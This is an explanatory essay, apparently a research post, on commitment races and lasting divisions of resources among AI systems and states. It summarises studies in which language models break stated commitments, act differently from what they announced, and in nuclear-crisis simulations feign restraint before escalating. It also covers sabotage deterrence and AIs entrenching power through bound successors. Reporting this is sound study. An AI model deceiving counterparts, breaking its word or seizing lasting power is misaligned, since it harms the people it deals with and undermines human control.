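A lone early committer ends up with 58 per cent more than anyone else. With nine committers the difference is only 13 per cent, and no AI would gain by switching, but everyone is much poorer than if nobody had committed. Power therefore tends to become concentrated when a long time passes between the first commitment and the next. If the next commitment follows quickly, power is spread more evenly but more is wasted. The concentration would be worse if the first committer could spend its winnings on making conflict more damaging to the others, since it could then demand more than 75.

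Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity would be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, whereas a large population would probably include some AIs that defend human interests. They accept that many AIs would be more dangerous than one if the AIs fought persistently, because people could die as bystanders. Clashing commitments can cause such fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment problems and selection pressures among seven factors that can lead to harm when many AIs interact. The Hawk–Dove example involves both, since owners who copy successful negotiators can fill a market with AIs that keep wasting the surplus.

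### How language models bargain

A direct test of a causal disposition would show a model a commitment that its rival can't undo and record whether the model gives way. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes suitable prompts, in some of which the other party only states its intentions, while in others it has signed a binding contract with independent verification and damages. A causal AI should trust the contract more. Much of the other evidence comes from games in which models aren't bound by what they say.

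Models don't seem to demand much in ordinary bargaining. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In one kind of game, each side names the share it wants, and the two demands can't add up to more than the total. When different models played each other, their demands averaged between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. A rival that could count on a model to ask for 40 per cent could take 60 per cent without committing to anything.

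A model's cooperation rate did little to predict how much it demanded. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. The last of the ten rounds is the most revealing, because no player can punish a defection made then. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as one would expect of a causal reasoner that had been protecting its reputation.

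These habits also change between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent over several releases, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. A rival that studied last year's model could therefore badly misjudge how the current one will behave.

Agreement can fail even when delay hurts both sides. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two copies of Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, negotiated over road space for self-driving and human-driven cars. They had five rounds, and each round of delay cut the value of any outcome by 10 per cent. If they failed to agree, each group of cars got space in proportion to its traffic. Of 1,080 negotiations, 330 ended without a deal. Agreeing to the proportional split in the first round would have been worth about 52 per cent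 more to both sides.

In every failed negotiation, at least one side answered pressure or dismissal by raising its demand. That happened in only 2.7 per cent of successful negotiations, where the model under pressure more often lowered its demand, even when its words stayed confrontational. Zhou and colleagues warn that these associations do not establish causation.

Concessions also vary between otherwise similar models. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models haggle over a price between $225,000 and $235,000. People scored about 0.60 to 0.65 on its index of rigidity. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04 and appeared to yield too early, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as the seller.

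The experiments on surrogate goals offer more direct evidence about threats. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as much as to real ones. A causal AI would ignore a threat that does it no harm. The researchers suggest the models behaved this way because they learned from texts in which people usually make threats only when the other side has some reason to fear them. They then rewrote the prompts to get more varied and sensible answers, so their main results don't show how often models give in by default.

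### Whether a model's word binds it

An AI can't gain much by announcing a commitment if others expect it to break its word. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their stated commitments in ten-round games played by groups of copies of the same model. The table shows the averages for four of the games.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Splitting a restaurant bill** | 97% | 27% | 98% |
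| **Deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded** | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| **Sharing a limited resource** | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| **Waiting for someone to volunteer** | 29% | 62% | 66% |

No model kept its commitments reliably in all four games. Llama models nearly always kept them when sharing a resource but almost never when splitting a bill. Behaviour also changed over repeated rounds. In a public goods game, GPT models broke 97 per cent of their commitments in the first round and 5 per cent in the last.

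*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily broke public promises out of self-interest in six one-shot games where the researchers chose each player's promise. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That isn't obvious, since people often feel less bound by promises that someone else chose for them. Still, a rival would be unwise to treat either kind of promise as a commitment. Someone who wants a language model to bind itself will need a contract, a deposit or locked code.

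### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They acted at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

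The models never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The most accommodating choice they made was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 per cent of their decisions. The opponent reduced its own aggression after only 25 per cent of 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats as well as attacks. After actual nuclear use or worse, it did so 18 per cent of the time.

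A causal AI might have behaved the same way, so this is weaker evidence against a tendency to yield than it looks. The announcements were not binding, and the models' actions matched their words only about 70 per cent of the time. Both sides acted at once, so no model ever faced a fixed commitment it could adapt to. The prompts may also have encouraged toughness, since they cast one leader as a risk-taker and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder for models to choose than escalation, or that models treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

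GPT-5.2's games fit the argument about predictable opponents more closely. In games without a deadline, it announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents came to rely on this and escalated, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Its larger nuclear arsenal didn't help, because its opponents didn't expect it to be used.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. In one, it behaved with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional move. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. But a rival that expected GPT-5.2 to give way would have been right in the open-ended games and badly wrong near a deadline. A commitment often works by leaving the other side one last chance to avoid disaster, so a rival would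 need to test an AI under that pressure.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also use threats to stop each other from building the most powerful AIs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build a superintelligent AI that could dominate the others, other states sabotage the project, first covertly or by cyberattack and as a last resort by physical attack. Because states expect this, none tries. The paper presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not as a call for attacks, and suggests ways to keep it stable.

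*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says such a regime may arise by default. It cites earlier sabotage of weapons programmes, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. For the regime to be stable, each side needs to see enough of the other's projects and be able to disrupt them.

How firmly a state has to bind itself depends on the kind of sabotage. If a state would lose little by carrying out a covert cyberattack and would want to do it anyway, announcing the attack is a warning in Schelling's sense and requires no commitment. But a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to doubt a threat to bomb its data centres, because when the time came, the threatening state's leaders might prefer to accept the rival's AI rather than risk a war.

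*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible, and that developers may learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks. States could then lose the threats that are easier to carry out and more believable, and have only missile strikes left. The paper considers that situation dangerously unstable, but still argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over an open race because it slows both sides down.

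The threat of sabotage also has to outweigh a large potential gain. Suppose a state would gain 100 by finishing a superintelligent AI and lose 50 if others wrecked the project. It would go ahead unless it thought sabotage was more than 67 per cent likely to succeed, whereas a 9 per cent chance of war was enough to deter an attacker in the Berlin example. To deter it, a rival therefore needs good intelligence and reliable means of attack.

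An AI project also lacks the kind of visible boundary that West Berlin had. Governments may disagree about when a large training run becomes an attempt at superintelligence, and a state that reasons causally would keep its project just below the limit it expected its rivals to enforce.

A state threatened with sabotage could make its own commitment, such as a public guarantee to retaliate for any attack on its data centres. If it made this guarantee binding before its rivals had bound themselves to sabotage, the rivals would have the last chance to avoid a war. If both sides bound themselves at the same time, one suspicious training run could trigger the sabotage and then the retaliation. Leaders can reduce that danger by leaving the final decision to humans, but each side then has more reason to hope that the other will back down.

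## Whether early commitments could fix lasting divisions of resources

If a rival takes 75 of 100 units from a causal AI this year, the two might still divide another 100 units differently next year. But some researchers think advanced AI could make an early advantage last for millions of years. If they are right, a party that committed a few weeks before the others might control most of the resources within reach of Earth.

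For a commitment to have this effect, four things have to be true:

1. A party makes the commitment early, before others have protected themselves.
2. The commitment survives when new people or AIs take over and circumstances change.
3. The side that gave way keeps giving way.
4. The first division shapes what each side owns after both have grown.

Even if each of these had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only about 24 per cent.

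A division of resources can be lasting even if people can still change it. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the future locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) A 75–25 split would count as locked in if it made the committer almost certain to end up with more than half, even if the exact share kept changing.

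### Holding on long enough

A commitment doesn't have to be permanent at first to lead to a lasting division of resources. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can hold power for 10 years may use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40. Similarly, a rival that has won 75 units could use some of them to make its commitment harder to undo.

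Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing control falls. Suppose the rival has a 10 per cent chance of losing control in the first period. If the risk halves in each later period, the rival has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing control. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, its chance of keeping control for fifty periods is about 0.5 per cent.

No ruler has yet brought the risk of losing power close to zero. Rulers have always died, failed to pass on their exact values, and met surprises from new technology, but MacAskill argues that advanced AI might remove all these limits. Ending aging alone might not prolong their rule much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, so other dangers must usually end a dictator's rule first.

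MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably but always settles in a slot. The comparison supports the idea that some division of resources will eventually become permanent. It gives less support to the idea that an early commitment will determine which one, since knowing where the ball started doesn't help a gambler predict where it will stop. MacAskill expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, and commitments in bargaining are at most one part of that. *Weak point in “most important century”*, whose writer had argued that this century could be decisive, names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the case and calls the earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

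### Binding successors

An AI that wants its demand to outlive it has to bind whatever replaces it. DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. MacAskill describes a fuller method for preserving a constitution, which could preserve a bargaining demand in the same way:

1. Train an AI to understand the commitment and to have enforcing it as its goal.
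2. Give it the power to do so, for example by making military and police robots obey it.
3. Store copies of it in several places.
4. Restart an original copy now and then to check that later versions, which have learned and changed, still follow the commitment.

The last step would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

Storing a commitment accurately is easier than making sure AIs keep following it. If three copies each have a 1 per cent chance of an error, and the errors are independent, a majority vote gets the wrong answer only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help if all the copies share a flaw, or if an AI's goals shift as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AIs often and having less experienced copies supervise the others. An institution that was very afraid of change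 could even stop its AIs from considering new philosophical ideas. A negotiator that did this might keep its demand but miss better deals.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They are less confident about keeping an AI's goals fixed than about storing them, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They also assume an institution with uncontested economic and military power, which a rival with 75 units may not have when it faces an AI with 25.

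Two evenly matched countries might still reach an equally durable arrangement by signing a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that independent "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two parties, which could persist even if both came to regret it.

With an enforced, permanent treaty, the AI would have to give way only once, when it signs. Without one, it compares 25 with 20 every year and might one year decide differently.

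However, a causal AI has more reason to resist a demand for a permanent share. Suppose there will be 100 units to divide every year for a hundred years, and the AI values each year equally. Signing a treaty for 25 a year is worth 2,500. The AI could instead refuse for one year, get 5 units less that year than if it had signed, and sign the following year if the rival hasn't backed down. If the rival does back down, the AI gets 50 in each of the remaining 99 years. Refusing is worth it if the rival has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of backing down. So the longer a treaty would last, the surer the AI must be that the rival's commitment is firm before signing is worthwhile.

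### Two successors that demand 60 per cent

DiGiovanni describes how two AIs could end up with incompatible demands even if neither is very greedy. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but the other needs time to verify the commitment. Both may therefore lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same, leaving their successors demanding 120 per cent between them.

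The risk that two AIs lock in clashing demands depends on how long each takes to verify the other's commitment. Suppose each picks a random moment in a 30-day period to commit, and holds back only if it has already verified that the other has committed. If verification takes an hour, both commit about 0.3 per cent of the time. If it takes ten days, both commit about 56 per cent of the time. Faster verification would therefore prevent many of these clashes, even if it didn't make the demands more modest.

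Each AI could add a clause that drops its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down invites higher demands. If only one had the clause, the other would get its 60 per cent for certain, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

How long the clash lasts depends on whether the commitments specify a fixed amount or a percentage. If each successor must demand 60 units and the total grows from 100 by 2 per cent a year, there is enough for both after a little over nine years. If each must demand 60 per cent, the demands remain incompatible however much the total grows. With the conflict payoffs of the standard example, they would get 20 units each and waste 60 in the first year, and the waste would grow with the total.

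### When giving way stops paying

A causal AI that accepts 25 units does so only because conflict would give it 20. Suppose its conflict payoff rises by 3 per cent a year, perhaps because it is building its own power supply, while the total stays at 100. In the eighth year the payoff passes 25 and the AI refuses the 25 units.

A flexible rival could ask for slightly less each year and keep most of its advantage for a long time. If the rival were permanently bound to demand exactly 75, both sides would get only their conflict payoffs from the eighth year on, and the rival would have done better with a commitment that expired. The features that make a commitment durable can therefore also make it fail when power shifts.

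A rival might see the shift coming and act before it happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss "Thucydides' Trap", the idea that a leading power may go to war with a rising one while it still has the lead. Rivals could then fight over a division of resources that would otherwise have changed gradually.

The AI could also replace itself with a successor that refuses unequal demands. But as explained earlier, a causal AI would design this reform to protect it only from new demands, leaving the oldest ones in place. DiGiovanni, citing Cooper and colleagues, says that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so later AIs may inherit them from earlier AIs or their builders. The AI's owner could still replace it with a more stubborn one.

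### How an early lead grows

If the two sides keep their 75 and 25 units and both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays at 3 to 1. If the committer grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI by 2 per cent, the ratio after *t* years is

3 × (1.03 / 1.02)^t

which doubles about every 71 years. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Committer's yearly growth | AI's yearly growth | Ratio at the start | After 71 years | After 142 years |
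|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 3% | 2% | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 2% | 3% | 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

In the last row, the AI catches up after about 113 years. In the long run, a one-percentage-point difference in growth matters more than the initial division. The initial division has a large effect on the distant future only if growth rates stay nearly equal or if having more makes a party grow faster.

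MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second of these conditions may hold after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose each side's growth rate is proportional to what it owns, and 75 units initially grow at 3 per cent a year while 25 units grow at 1 per cent. The ratio reaches 6 to 1 after 20 years and 21 to 1 after 30, whereas two sides that started with 50 each would stay level. Growth like this can't continue for long, because the larger side's holdings would become infinite after about 33 years. But by the time growth slows, the larger side's lead might be too great for the AI to reverse.

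A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* mentions an argument that a party with more than half of all resources would gain a growing share of world output in these conditions, provided it doesn't trade. Trade can weaken the effect because a smaller party can buy the ideas and machines the larger one has developed.

The committer may also have to spend resources on enforcement, while the AI can invest the equivalent resources. The committer needs inspectors, weapons or idle capacity to keep its threat believable for as long as the AI might resist. If this lowered the committer's growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year while the AI grew at 3 per cent, the committer would follow the path in the last row of the table.

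### Claims to space

A growing economy on Earth would eventually run short of energy and materials, so much of the literature on lasting divisions of resources is about space. The Sun produces more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. The first country or company to use a large part of that energy could outgrow all the others without attacking them or making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which had better military technology than many of its neighbours and expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900. It has remained powerful through several changes of regime, largely because of that land.

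Other stars might come within reach soon afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable. Sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. The probes would carry machines that could build an industrial base on arrival.

They also think star systems may be much easier to defend than to capture, which strategists call defence dominance. If so, whoever settles a system first could keep it indefinitely, and the division of resources would stay as it was when settlement began. In the growth table, settling at the start would fix the ratio at 3 to 1. Settling 71 years later would fix it at 6 to 1 or 1.5 to 1, depending on who had grown faster.

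The method of allocation matters too. Under "finders keepers", the party that can launch the most probes first gets the most stars. In an auction, a party with three times the AI's wealth could outbid it for any one star system, though not for all of them at once.

Defence dominance would protect both the AI's stars and the committer's. A committer that had taken 75 per cent of the stars could keep them but would find it hard to take the rest by force. This makes further conquest less likely and a lasting unequal division more likely.

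The committer might also lose control of the settlers. Sending an order to a colony 100 light years away and getting a reply would take 200 years, so the committer would have to build any obligation into the settlers before they left. Finnveden and colleagues think each expedition could carry the same stable goals, along with agreed rules for settling differences if two branches later met. If that failed, the colonies might keep their stars but stop sharing the committer's aims.

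### A test from 1494

European monarchs tried to divide much of the world in advance. In 1493, after Columbus's first voyage, Pope Alexander VI granted Spain the lands west of a line 100 leagues beyond the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. Portugal objected and was strong enough to force a change, so Spain's original claim lasted only about a year. In 1494 the two kingdoms signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim new lands west of the line, and Portugal could claim those to the east.

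France, England and the Netherlands, which had not signed the treaty, ignored it. All three founded colonies in the Americas, and in the seventeenth century the Dutch took over much of Portugal's spice trade in Asia.

The treaty didn't specify where the line ran on the far side of the world, so both signatories claimed the Moluccas, the islands where cloves grew. In 1529 Spain gave up its claim for 350,000 ducats. In South America, Portuguese settlers moved far west of the line, and in 1750 the Treaty of Madrid recognised Portugal's right to much of the land they had occupied.

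The treaty had one large and lasting effect. It allowed Portugal to claim Brazil when its ships arrived there in 1500, and Brazilians still speak Portuguese. The early agreement helped determine which of two kingdoms would colonise a large territory, but it didn't settle how Europeans would divide the world.

Newcomers could upset a division between an AI and a rival that committed first in the same way. Suppose an outsider starts with 10 units and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other two have 100 between them and grow by 2 per cent. The outsider overtakes both combined after about 79 years. The rival still has three times as much as the AI, but its share of the total has fallen from 68 per cent to less than 38 per cent.

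Spain and Portugal couldn't patrol the whole Atlantic, whereas a future power might be able to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour at 2022 prices, or about $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. They expected the price to fall a long way. A dominant institution could probably afford to watch everyone, and could stop newcomers from building rival armies or leaving for space. Two parties that had divided the resources would have to act together to stop newcomers, and either might prefer to ally with a newcomer against the other. The AI with 25 units would have the stronger reason to seek such an alliance.

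### Unequal shares, lasting conflict and lost options

Early commitments could do lasting harm in different ways. The table assumes the two sides have 100 units to divide every year, except in the last row, where a new technology has raised the total to 120.

| Outcome | Yearly result | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasting unequal division** | 75 and 25 | The AI keeps accepting, or has signed a treaty that it can't leave |
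| **Lasting conflict** | 20 and 20 | Both successors are bound to incompatible demands |
| **Loss of later options** | 50 and 50, although 60 and 60 is possible | An old rule stops one side from agreeing to the change |

An unequal division wastes nothing, and the committer could still choose to share more later. In a lasting conflict, both sides would gain by settling but neither can. Parties can lose options even when no one makes an aggressive demand. For example, two cautious developers might each forbid their AI from ever changing how it bargains, which would prevent both AIs from using any arrangement thought of later.

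DiGiovanni worries about this kind of loss with safe Pareto improvements, the measures discussed earlier for making failed bargaining less destructive. An early commitment could leave an AI unable to adopt such a measure, or remove the other side's reason to agree to it. He proposes a checklist of warning signs that AIs and their overseers could consult before committing. But he accepts that a checklist would help less if most of the danger came from commitment races, because parties in a hurry might not stop to use it.

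Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will be strongest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each promise to share power if it is the first to build superintelligent AI, because each would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources than a 20 per cent chance of all of them. That preference makes sense only if extra resources are worth less to a country the more it has. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make the promise. Waiting to commit can therefore rule out an agreement that would have kept the winner from taking everything.

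A party can also limit the damage by giving its commitments an end date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends this for major new laws and institutions, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. One option for space is a ban on large claims that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

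An expiry date could start a new race to commit, because each side would have a reason to bind itself for the next term before the other did. The original agreement could prevent this with an enforceable clause that splits the units evenly if the two sides fail to agree on new terms. The AI would then get 50 units by refusing, so a rival would gain nothing by committing to demand 75.
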